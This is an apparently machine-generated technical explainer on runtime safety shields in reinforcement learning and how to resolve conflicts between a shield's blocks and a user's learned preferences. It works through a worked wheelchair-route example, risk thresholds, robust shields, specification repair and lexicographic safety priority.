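# Resolving conflicts between runtime safety shields and learned user preferences

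## What a shield does, what a learned preference is, and when they conflict

A shield is a runtime component that prevents an agent from executing actions that violate a safety specification, within an assumed model of the environment. The agent is usually a program that controls a drone, robot arm or vehicle and has been trained by trial and error to maximise reward. When the agent serves one particular person, designers can base the reward on a learned preference, which is a ranking or utility over actions or outcomes that the program estimates from the user's choices, comparisons or corrections.

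A designer writes the safety specification in advance, while the system learns the user's preferences from their choices and updates them with each new choice. In many decisions, the shield permits the user's preferred action. When it doesn't, the system needs a rule for whether the shield or the preference takes priority, and for what to do instead of the blocked action.

Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed attaching a small, automatically constructed corrector to a reactive system (a circuit or controller that responds continuously to inputs) when the system is too complex to verify as a whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) adapted it to environments where some risk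 always remains.

### States, actions and bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, models the world as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states and a set of actions available in each state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

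The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The cells are the states, and the four compass directions are the actions. Wind makes the outcomes uncertain. From cell 4A, the action "north" takes the drone to cell 4B with probability $p$ and to cell 5B, which is a building, with probability $1-p$.

A reward function represents both a crash and a late delivery as low numbers. A designer can attach a heavy penalty to crashes, and the agent will probably crash less, but the penalty does not guarantee safety, even after training ends. The safety specification, by contrast, formally defines what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated small probability.

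In the formal sense that Alshiekh and colleagues use, a safety requirement is one for which every violation becomes final within a finite time, so that nothing the system does afterwards can repair it. Examples are "the water tank never falls below one litre" and "once open, the valve stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety requirement, because however long the drone has flown without arriving, it could still arrive later.

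### Computing the permitted actions

A shield that only checks whether the proposed action leads straight into an unsafe state is simple, but it often intervenes too late. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe when parked and lethal at high speed. In the high-speed case, the shield needed to block an action the driver took some seconds earlier.

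The classical shield therefore accounts for future steps. It is built by modelling the agent and the environment as players in a game, ignoring probabilities and allowing for every move the environment could make. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states.

1. Put every unsafe state, such as a collision, into the set of dangerous states.
2. Find each remaining state in which every available action leaves the environment some response that leads into the dangerous set. Add those states to the set.
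3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing new.

Game theorists call the remaining states the winning region. In each of these states, the shield permits exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all stay in the region. At least one such action exists, because otherwise step 2 would have removed the state, so a system that starts in the region always has a permitted action. The running time grows linearly with the size of the state graph, but that graph can be enormous.

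In the drone example, the first pass flags cell 4A because the wind can push the drone into the building at 5B whether it heads north or east from there. Later passes add cells two and three steps away from a crash.

Such a shield can block an action before any danger is visible, as the water tank example in Alshiekh and colleagues shows. The level must stay below 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to two litres per second, and the valve must hold each setting for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is within the limit, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring it to 100. Someone watching the tank without doing this calculation would think the shield was forbidding a harmless action.

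Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for shielding, and later work has kept both. The combined system must satisfy the specification, and the shield must be minimally interfering (maximally permissive), meaning it never changes the behaviour of an agent that already meets the specification. The classical construction meets both requirements. It disables an action only when permitting it would make the specification impossible to guarantee, so the agent can follow the user's preferences as far as the specification and the model allow.

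The model can be coarse. The drone's shield needs only the features that affect collisions, not the temperature or the delivery address. But the guarantee applies only to the model. A shield can keep the drone out of every state that the model labels a collision, yet the drone may still hit a glass door if its camera software doesn't recognise the door as an obstacle.

### Accepting some risk

The classical construction ignores likelihood, so it treats a rare gust the same as a steady wind. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield built this way may block most actions. In some environments it can permit none. The alternative is to account for probabilities and accept a small amount of risk.

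Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ in a form that amounts to

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\cdot v(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $v(s')$ is the lowest probability of an unsafe outcome that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most $\delta$. This number is the safety threshold, the highest probability of an unsafe outcome that the specification accepts over a stated period.

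Since $v$ assumes the most careful possible behaviour from the next step onwards, the formula measures the danger that an action makes unavoidable. It does not predict what the agent will actually do. Designers usually measure risk over a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, because an event with a small fixed probability at every step becomes almost certain over unlimited time.

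The drone survey demonstrates how the threshold changes a route. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shields limited the risk over 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With no shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around them and earned a lower final reward. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more than the unshielded one. The demonstration used a single small grid world, so the size of the effect means little, but the pattern makes sense because the shield kept those agents from exploring routes that end in crashes.

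Heck and colleagues prove that, unlike a classical shield, a probabilistic shield cannot in general both keep total risk below a threshold and leave every sufficiently safe agent alone.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

Designers can place a shield on either side of the agent's decision. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of permitted actions before it chooses:

$$\text{Permitted}(s)=\{a : \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\}.$$

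A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is not permitted. The designer sets the rule for choosing the replacement, which might be a fixed command such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest. If no action is permitted in a state, the pre-shield of Pranger and Könighofer allows the least risky ones.

The same safety calculation can drive a pre-shield or a post-shield, and Heck and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. The shield's placement still affects how much the user's preference influences the action. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent can still pick its favourite from those that remain. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts a restricted list of actions, and some do not. A post-shield can be added to almost any agent, even one that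 has finished training, but a crude replacement rule can discard the preference. For example, the vehicle may simply stop when the user wanted the quick way. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent rank actions and the shield execute the first safe one. If the ranking covers all the actions and follows the learned utility, the post-shield executes the same action that an agent behind a pre-shield would have chosen.

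### Learning a preference from comparisons

Most people can say which of two routes they would rather take, but few can say that one is worth 7 and the other 4. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives this as the main attraction of learning from pairwise comparisons. *PrefO2O* (2026) adds that comparisons are often easier to give than demonstrations, which require the user to show the right action at each moment. In robotics, the user typically watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks one or declares a tie.

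To turn the picks into a utility, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every option $a$ has a hidden score $u(a)$, and that the user prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(u(a)-u(b))\big)}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has about a 95% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If a neural network computes the scores, instead of a table storing them, the program can also predict choices between options the user has never seen.

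The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 10 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the comparison data don't determine how to weigh it against a probability of collision. A designer who wants to trade one against the other has to get that weighting from another source.

The size of a gap reflects how regularly the user picks one option over the other, but it doesn't measure how much the user would mind losing the preferred option. Someone who takes the left-hand door 20 times out of 21 produces a gap of about 3, whether the reason is a faint habit or a painful shoulder.

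A user's real choices may not fit any set of scores. If a user prefers the garden path to the corridor, the corridor to the lift, and the lift to the garden path, no scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the standard fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, giving the most weight to the pairs that appear most often in the data. The program still produces a ranking that looks definite, but part of it reflects which questions the program happened to ask.

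A wrong preference makes a chatbot's answers worse. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review of robots that keep learning after deployment, notes that a wrong preference can become a safety problem in a machine that exerts force. That risk is one reason to add a shield.

### When the two conflict

Alshiekh and colleagues assumed a division of labour between the specification and the learner. For a self-driving car, the specification would cover lanes, red lights and speed limits, and the learner would handle the driver's personal preferences, such as arriving quickly but driving smoothly. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) uses a similar division to personalise robots. The robot learns its user's preferences within the freedom left by the constraints on its plan.

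The division works as long as the user's favourite lies among the permitted actions. Write $A(s)$ for the actions available in state $s$, and $a^*$ for the one with the highest learned utility:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A(s)} u(s,a).$$

A conflict occurs when $a^*$ lies outside $\text{Permitted}(s)$. If several actions tie for first place, there is a conflict only when the shield blocks all of them. The gap between the utility of $a^*$ and that of the best permitted action roughly measures how much the user loses, subject to the reservations above about what such gaps mean. Both $a^*$ and $\text{Permitted}(s)$ depend on estimates, so a conflict can occur even if the user does not want $a^*$ or $a^*$ is not dangerous.

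Conflict differs from interference, which is any case in which the shield removes or changes an action the agent would have taken, so counting interventions does not measure conflicts. A half-trained agent trying actions at random will trigger its shield constantly, regardless of what the user wants. A conflict can also exist without any interference. An agent that has trained behind a shield for months may have stopped proposing a blocked action, leaving no interventions in the log, even though the user would still choose that action.

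### A wheelchair with three routes

*CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype powered wheelchair that can plan its own path. Twenty-one adults without impairments rode it through an obstacle course in a corridor, twice in each of three modes. The chair collided 158 times when it drove itself, 27 times under manual control and 18 times when user and software shared control. The researchers attributed the autonomous mode's poor result partly to its search for the shortest route, which took the chair too close to obstacles. Everyone used the modes in the same order, with shared control last, so practice may have reduced collisions in that mode. Practice is unlikely to explain the autonomous result, since the riders were not steering.

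Suppose a powered wheelchair can take its user to the same destination by three routes. The numbers in the table are invented and are far lower than the collision rates in that corridor.

| Route | Learned utility | Collision probability per trip | Permitted at a threshold of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.004 | No |
| Middle | 7 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| Long | 4 | 0 | Yes |

The short route carries four times the permitted risk, an average of one collision in 250 trips, so the shield blocks it. But its learned utility is 3 higher than the middle route's, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the user prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95.3%. The shield and the learned preference conflict because the route with the highest utility is outside the permitted set.

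With a pre-shield, the chair chooses between the middle and long routes and takes the middle one, which lowers utility by 3 units. A post-shield that always substitutes the least risky action would send the user on the long route, which lowers utility by 6. The threshold matters just as much as the type of shield. A threshold of 0.004 removes the conflict, while a threshold of zero, the standard of a classical shield, rules out the middle route as well.

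The example treats the choice of route as a single action that commits the chair from the start. A shield that checks every movement could behave differently, because it calculates risk as if the chair will behave as carefully as possible from the next step on. At the entrance to the short route the chair can still turn back, so the risk of entering is close to zero and the shield permits it. The shield would block the chair further along, where turning back no longer brings the risk under the threshold, and the user would be stopped partway down a route the shield had let the chair enter.

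## Finding out why a preferred action is blocked

When the shield blocks the wheelchair's short route, there are four possible causes. The route may be dangerous. The shield's model may overestimate the risk. The safety specification may be wrong or out of date. Or the program may have learned the preference wrongly, and the user wouldn't choose the short route if asked. In all four cases, the user sees the chair take another route. The remedies differ, though, so a designer who guesses the cause may loosen a rule that was protecting someone.

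### Reading the trace

A shield blocks an action because its model contains at least one path from that action to an unsafe state. An assessor can extract this path, called a trace, and read it step by step. Software that builds controllers from logical rules already produces something similar. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses a counter-strategy, an example of how the environment can force the system to break a rule.

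In an invented trace for the short route, the chair enters a narrow passage, a door opens outwards into it, and the chair hits the door because it needs 1.2 metres to stop but has only 0.8. Someone who knows the building can check each step. If every step can happen, the danger is real. If the owner took the door off its hinges last year, the model is wrong at that step. If the "door" is a lightweight curtain, the model may have the events right, but the specification is wrong to count contact with it as a collision.

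A trace shows that harm is possible in the model, but a threshold of 0.001 limits the probability of harm. The short route's risk of 0.004 is the combined probability of many harmful paths, so the assessor should start with the most probable ones and note how much of the total they cover.

### Recomputing the risk with milder assumptions

If the steps are plausible but the total looks too high, the assessor can recompute the risk while changing one assumption at a time, starting with how other people behave. Pranger and Könighofer's software can calculate the risk from chance events, such as an agent slipping at random near lava, or from an adversary trying to catch the agent. In a corridor, the adversarial calculation treats every pedestrian as someone trying to get hit. If the shield blocks the route under that assumption but permits it when pedestrians move as they usually do, the designer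 has to decide whether the assumption is reasonable.

A second possible cause is the shield's transition probabilities. Some shields, including the one in Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the designer to know the safety-relevant dynamics, but designers usually have only estimates from limited data. A shield can account for this by replacing each probability with an interval and calculating the risk at both extremes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and permits it.

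In the notation of the previous section, the robust calculation is

$$\text{risk}_{\max}(s,a)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\cdot v_{\max}(s').$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions over next states that the data do not rule out. The term $v_{\max}(s')$ is the earlier $v(s')$, computed with the worst transition probabilities in the sets.

An assessor can find out why the shield blocks an action by checking both ends of the interval. If even the lower bound exceeds the threshold, the action is too risky at every value in the interval. If only the upper bound does, the shield is blocking the action for lack of data. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield's output does not distinguish these two cases.

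### What robust shielding costs

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) treats the worst case as a game in which the agent picks actions and an imagined adversary picks transition probabilities from sets of possible values. To build these sets, the software samples each action many times in a simulator, counts how often each next state follows, and computes a confidence interval for each probability. The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation and tracks how much remains as the agent moves.

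They prove, under mild assumptions, that the shield allows only policies that keep the worst-case risk within the threshold, and that it allows all such policies if it is computed exactly. The guarantee also holds in the real environment if the sets contain the true probabilities, and the researchers chose the intervals so that this is true with 95% confidence. The result looks like the combination that Heck and colleagues ruled out, but it seems to differ because the agent here must also choose how to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states, so the shield does more than filter an ordinary agent's actions.

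The caution causes problems when data are scarce. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields in six simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery movement, the smallest samples left the sets so wide that no shield could meet the required safety probability. With more data, the robust shields kept the agent well within the permitted risk, but the agent earned less than it did behind a shield that used the true probabilities. The gap narrowed as the samples grew. Agents behind shields built from single best estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the safety threshold. The researchers ran only 15 evaluation episodes per configuration, on three random seeds, which is too few to measure a 5% risk precisely, although the proof doesn't depend on those runs.

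Brorholt and colleagues measured the downside of their shield, which begins with no data and updates its model as the agent explores. In one task, the agent collected rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that could pull it in.

| Shield in the gravity task | Average reward | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Robust, with a learned model | 8.27 | 3.9% |
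| Given the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

When the agent didn't know the probabilities, it earned less than half as much reward at about the same risk. A user would experience some of that loss as needless blocking.

Pessimism can steer an agent away from the safer option. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although an untried one may have been safer. A wheelchair that has always taken the middle route could have the same problem, because it would have plenty of data on that route and wide intervals on the others.

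Shortening a shield's lookahead is a poor way to test whether it is too pessimistic, because this can remove the conflict by leaving out part of the danger. Brorholt and colleagues built a crossroads task in which the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a small risk at every step. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road. A lookahead of 75 steps or fewer left out enough of the risk that the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe.

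### Shields that adapt to unknown environments

If a shield blocks an action for lack of data, someone or something has to collect it. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, found that a model learned from a few early observations often classed safe actions as unsafe. They changed their shield to permit actions the agent had never tried. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps, which is tolerable in a simulator but not with a person in the chair. Without these random choices, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better ones.

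*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024; European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) presents ADVICE, a post-shield that uses past outcomes and doesn't need a model of the environment.

1. The agent first acts without a shield, and the software labels the actions that completed a task as safe and those that ended in failure as unsafe.
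2. A neural network learns to place similar combinations of state and action close together.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the shield looks up the nearest labelled examples and permits the action if at least $K$ of them are safe.
4. After each episode, the shield raises $K$ by one if recent violations are clearly above their longer-term level and lowers it by one if they are clearly below. $K$ never falls below half the number of neighbours.

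Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE leads to about 50% fewer safety violations than the best competing methods. However, it provides no protection during the first 500 to 1,000 episodes, and it executes the original action if it finds no safe alternative.

This design makes a block harder to diagnose because the assessor has no path to read, only a list of similar past cases. And since $K$ changes, the shield may block an action today that it permitted yesterday, even if nothing in the corridor has changed.

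Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, keep an explicit model. An expert designs the shield but leaves some quantities unknown, and the software infers them at runtime using statistically sound methods. The shield has a probabilistic safety guarantee, and people can still inspect its assumptions.

### Comparing predicted with logged risk

Trip logs provide a check on the model that doesn't depend on its assumptions. If they show clearly fewer collisions than predicted, that is evidence that the model is too pessimistic. A higher count than predicted is weaker evidence that the model is wrong, because it may only reflect careless driving later in the trip, which the risk formula leaves out.

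The log has to be long. If the middle route's predicted risk of 0.0008 is correct, 1,000 trips will pass without a collision 45% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the prediction is too high. A clean record of 10,000 trips would be strong evidence, since it would occur only about three times in 10,000 if the prediction were correct.

The short route has no log because the shield has blocked it. The owner could arrange supervised trips, with an attendant ready to stop the chair. How many collision-free trips would justify unblocking the route?

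If the true risk per trip is $p$, the probability of $n$ trips without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.001 on the collision probability after 3,000 collision-free trips, which matches the chair's threshold. The two-sided intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are slightly stricter and would require about 3,700 trips.

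The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and that conditions don't change, but both assumptions can easily fail. A wet floor raises the risk of every trip that day, and a software update or new furniture makes earlier trips poor evidence about later ones. At four trips a day, the test would last about two years. If the attendant grabs the chair just before it hits something, the trip has to count as a collision, because otherwise the log would measure the attendant's skill.

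The test also rejects many routes that are safe enough:

| True risk per trip | Expected collisions in 3,000 trips | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (the model's figure) | 12 | About 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.001 (the threshold) | 3 | 5% |
| 0.0008 (same as the middle route) | 2.4 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 74% |

If the short route were exactly as safe as the middle route, which the shield already permits, it would fail the test 91% of the time. If the model is accurate, the test should also result in about 12 collisions or last-second rescues.

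A shorter trial can still be useful. After 750 trips without a collision, the upper bound is 0.004, so the assessor has reason to suspect that the model's figure is too high. But the bound is still four times the threshold, so the block should stay. If the threshold were zero, no number of trips would be enough, because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note, their confidence interval cannot prove that an event is impossible from the fact that it hasn't occurred.

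### Repairing an outdated specification

More driving data won't correct a faulty rule. Georgescu and colleagues developed a way to repair a shield's rules during deployment. They write the rules in GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), a fragment of linear temporal logic, which is a language for stating what must happen always, next or eventually. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet as long as those assumptions hold. Software can compute a controller from GR(1) rules in polynomial time, whereas the full logic requires doubly exponential time. This makes it practical to recompute the shield while the system is in use.

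The main example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee requires the pump to run after the water gets high. Another requires it to stay off after methane appears, because pumping could cause an explosion. The two are compatible only because the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

What triggers a repair is an observed breach of an assumption. When a monitor detects high water and methane at the same time, the system pauses the agent and takes these steps:

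1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow the events that just occurred. Here it can drop the claim that methane and high water never coincide.
2. It checks whether a controller can still meet all the original guarantees. If so, it builds a new shield and the guarantees stay as they were.
3. If not, it generates counter-strategies and uses them to weaken the guarantees until a controller can meet them.
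4. It builds a new shield from the repaired rules.

In the mine, step 3 changes the first guarantee from

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{high water}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\text{pump})$$

to

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{high water}\wedge\neg\text{methane}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\text{pump}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The pump must now run after high water only if there is no methane.

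Georgescu and colleagues show that the repaired guarantees hold in any environment that satisfies the new assumptions, and that the agent has a permitted action in its current state, so it can continue. The shield enforces the original guarantees in full only if the repair stops at step 2, because step 3 weakens them.

In the mine simulation, the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired rules in every evaluation episode, while a fixed shield with both original guarantees satisfied them in none. Average rewards were similar, at −765 for the adaptive shield and −747 for the fixed one. In a modified version of the video game Seaquest, a submarine began using oxygen twice as fast partway through its supply. The adaptive shield never let the submarine run out, while the fixed one failed in every episode. The agent's average reward still fell from 225 in training to 59, partly because the task had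 become harder. The method needs a finite list of discrete states, and repairs can be slow when the specification is large.

The researchers describe the repair as automatic, but logic alone does not determine which guarantee to weaken. Weakening the methane rule would also have resolved the contradiction. They kept it because they judged an explosion to be the worse outcome. For a wheelchair, someone responsible for the user's safety should make that choice.

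Repairs also begin only when an assumption is breached, and an overly strict rule does not breach one. If the specification still bans a passage because of building work that ended in March, the chair never goes there and no repair begins. A repair can also block more actions, as it did in Seaquest, where allowing for faster oxygen loss left fewer permitted actions. The assessor therefore has to compare the written rules with the building as it is now, and a user's complaint is a good reason to do so.

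### Asking the user again

The easiest test is to ask the user about the specific case, because the program may have inferred the short route's score from choices in other corridors, or from choices the user made before an injury healed. It helps to name the trip, for example, "From the bedroom to the kitchen this morning, would you take the short route or the middle one?"

Under the learned scores, the user should pick the short route 95.3% of the time. One answer for the middle route could be a whim. If the user picks it at least twice in three separate questions, the scores are probably wrong, because the chance of that result under those scores is less than 1%. This assumes the answers are independent, so it is better to ask on different days than three times in a row.

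The assessor should then ask again with the risk included: "Would you still take it if the chair hit something once in 250 trips?" A user who now switches to the middle route did prefer the short one, but only while believing it was safe. The program had learned a real preference about speed and applied it to a choice that also involved collisions. (Preferences learned behind a shield can also have a bias of their own, because the user rarely gets to choose the blocked options.)

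A firm yes to both questions confirms the preference, but it is not evidence that the route is safe.

### What each diagnosis implies

If the route is dangerous, the shield should keep blocking it. The program should still keep the preference on record, because the user does want that route, and this may matter when choosing a replacement or deciding whether the user can demand an exception.

If the model is too pessimistic, the designer should refine it at the step where the trace or the interval shows the problem, and keep the block until the recalculated risk is within the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.004 would also unblock the short route, but it would loosen the limit for every other action the shield checks.

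If the specification is wrong, its owner should fix the rule, rebuild the shield and recheck the other routes, because the same rule may have wrongly blocked or allowed actions there.

If the program learned the preference wrongly, it should relearn it from the new answers without changing the chair's safety shield. The conflict ends once the middle route has the highest score.

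## Deciding whether safety always comes before preference

Suppose the assessor has confirmed that the short route carries a collision risk of 0.004 per trip and that the user still wants to take it after hearing that figure. The chair now needs a rule for ranking the routes, and there are three main candidates.

A weighted sum puts a price $C$ on risk and subtracts it from utility:

$$\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}\big[u(s,a)-C\cdot\text{risk}(s,a)\big].$$

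Strict lexicographic priority works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The chair finds the actions with the lowest risk and uses the preference to choose among those that tie:

$$\arg\max_{a\in M(s)}u(s,a),\qquad M(s)=\arg\min_{a\in A(s)}\text{risk}(s,a).$$

Thresholded lexicographic priority lets the preference decide among all the actions that meet a fixed standard:

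$$\arg\max_{a\,:\,\text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta}u(s,a).$$

An agent that follows the learned utility behind a pre-shield already behaves this way.

### The wheelchair under each rule

Under the weighted sum, the short route scores higher than the middle one when $10-0.004C>7-0.0008C$, or $C<3/0.0032=937.5$. The middle route scores higher than the long one when $7-0.0008C>4$, or $C<3{,}750$.

| Rule | Setting | Route |
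|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $C$ below 937.5 | Short |
| Weighted sum | $C$ between 937.5 and 3,750 | Middle |
| Weighted sum | $C$ above 3,750 | Long |
| Strict priority | None needed | Long |
| Thresholded priority | $\delta=0.001$ | Middle |

$C$ is the number of utility points the designer would give up to prevent one collision that would otherwise be certain. The designer can't infer this number from the user's comparisons.

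A weighted sum with $C=1{,}000$ and a threshold of 0.001 both send the chair down the middle route, so watching this trip wouldn't reveal which rule is in use. The two rules diverge when an estimate is wrong or a new route opens.

### Errors in the preference model

The main argument for giving safety priority is that it prevents errors in the preference model from increasing risk. At $C=1{,}000$, the short route scores 6, the middle route 6.2 and the long route 4. If the program overestimates the short route's utility by one point, at 11 instead of 10, the short route scores 7 and is chosen, though any overestimate above 0.2 would have the same effect. The chair then takes a route with five times the collision risk because of a mistake about what the user likes.

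Under the thresholded rule, the short route stays blocked whether its learned utility is 11 or 1,000. An error in the learned utilities can still lead the system to choose the less pleasant of two permitted routes, but it can't raise the risk above the threshold.

A one-point error is easy to make. If the short route's lead over the middle one rises from 3 points to 4, its predicted share of picks rises only from 95.3% to 98.2%, or from about 38 to about 39 picks in 40 comparisons.

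A weighted sum also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the user starts choosing more consistently, and all three utilities double to 20, 14 and 8. The ranking stays the same, but the penalty needed to rule out the short route doubles to 1,875. With $C$ still at 1,000, the chair switches to the short route, although the user may not want it any more strongly than before. The designer therefore has to recheck $C$ whenever the program updates its scores.

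A higher penalty gives some protection. At $C=3{,}000$, the chair takes the short route only if the program overestimates that route's score by more than 6.6 points. But the learned scores have no upper limit, so a large enough error outweighs any fixed penalty, and the user loses the middle route if $C$ is raised above 3,750.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) made the same argument for self-driving cars. They wanted cars to learn local habits from data, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle. They argued that if the safety rules rank above everything learned, the car can adapt without compromising safety, even if someone has tampered with the data. This works only if the learned part has no influence on the safety rules. If the same trip data also train the wheelchair's risk model, bad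 data can unblock a route by making it look safe.

Giving safety priority does not protect against errors in the risk model. If the shield underestimates the short route's risk at 0.0009, the thresholded rule permits that route and the chair takes it, as it would under the weighted sum. With some risk errors, though, the thresholded rule fails in the safer direction. If the shield puts the middle route's risk at 0.0011 instead of 0.0008, the thresholded rule falls back to the long route. At $C=1{,}000$, the weighted sum instead chooses the short route, which still scores 6, over the middle route, which now scores 5.9.

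### What strict priority gives up

Strict priority needs neither an exchange rate between risk and utility nor a risk threshold, but it gives up any amount of preference for a negligible gain in safety. The chair would take the long route even if the middle route's risk were one in a billion and its utility were 1,000. It would never leave the bedroom if staying there were slightly safer than any trip. Preference would rarely affect the choice, because it only breaks exact ties in risk, and these are rare in practice when software computes risk to many decimal places.

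One way to soften the rule is to treat nearly equal options as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) keeps every action whose value on the first objective is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. The tolerance is measured from the best available option, whereas a threshold is fixed. If the safest route had a risk of 0.003, a tolerance of 0.001 would permit the short route at 0.004, while a threshold of 0.001 would rule out every route.

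Skalse and colleagues present this as an advantage when the designer doesn't know how much safety is achievable. For a wheelchair it could be a drawback, because more risk is permitted in more dangerous surroundings.

Small tolerances can also add up over a long task. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once learning has converged, the loss on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\tau$ is the tolerance the designer set for a single decision, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that reduces the value of each reward for every step of delay. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total loss can reach 100 times $\tau$.

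### The continuity objection

Decision theorists have a more formal complaint about strict priority. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences can be represented by the expected value of a single number, its utility, exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
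- **Transitivity:** an agent that ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$, and $q$ at least as high as $r$, ranks $p$ at least as high as $r$.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if $q$ ranks between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Strict priority for safety violates continuity. Let $p$ be the middle route without a collision, $q$ the long route without a collision, and $r$ a collision. Any mixture of $p$ and $r$ with a positive chance of collision ranks below $q$. When the chance is zero, the mixture is just $p$, which ranks above $q$, so no mixture ranks equal to $q$. Most people don't rank outcomes this way, since they cross a road to buy a newspaper, accepting a tiny chance of death for a small benefit.

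Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, worked out what an agent's preferences look like without full continuity. They start from a 1954 theorem by Hausner, who showed that the other three axioms still lead to expected utility, except that each outcome's utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. The theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues settle this with an axiom they call Safety First. It assumes an outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that, for all safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and every $\varepsilon>0$,

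$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even the smallest chance of the unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They keep continuity for choices among safe lotteries.

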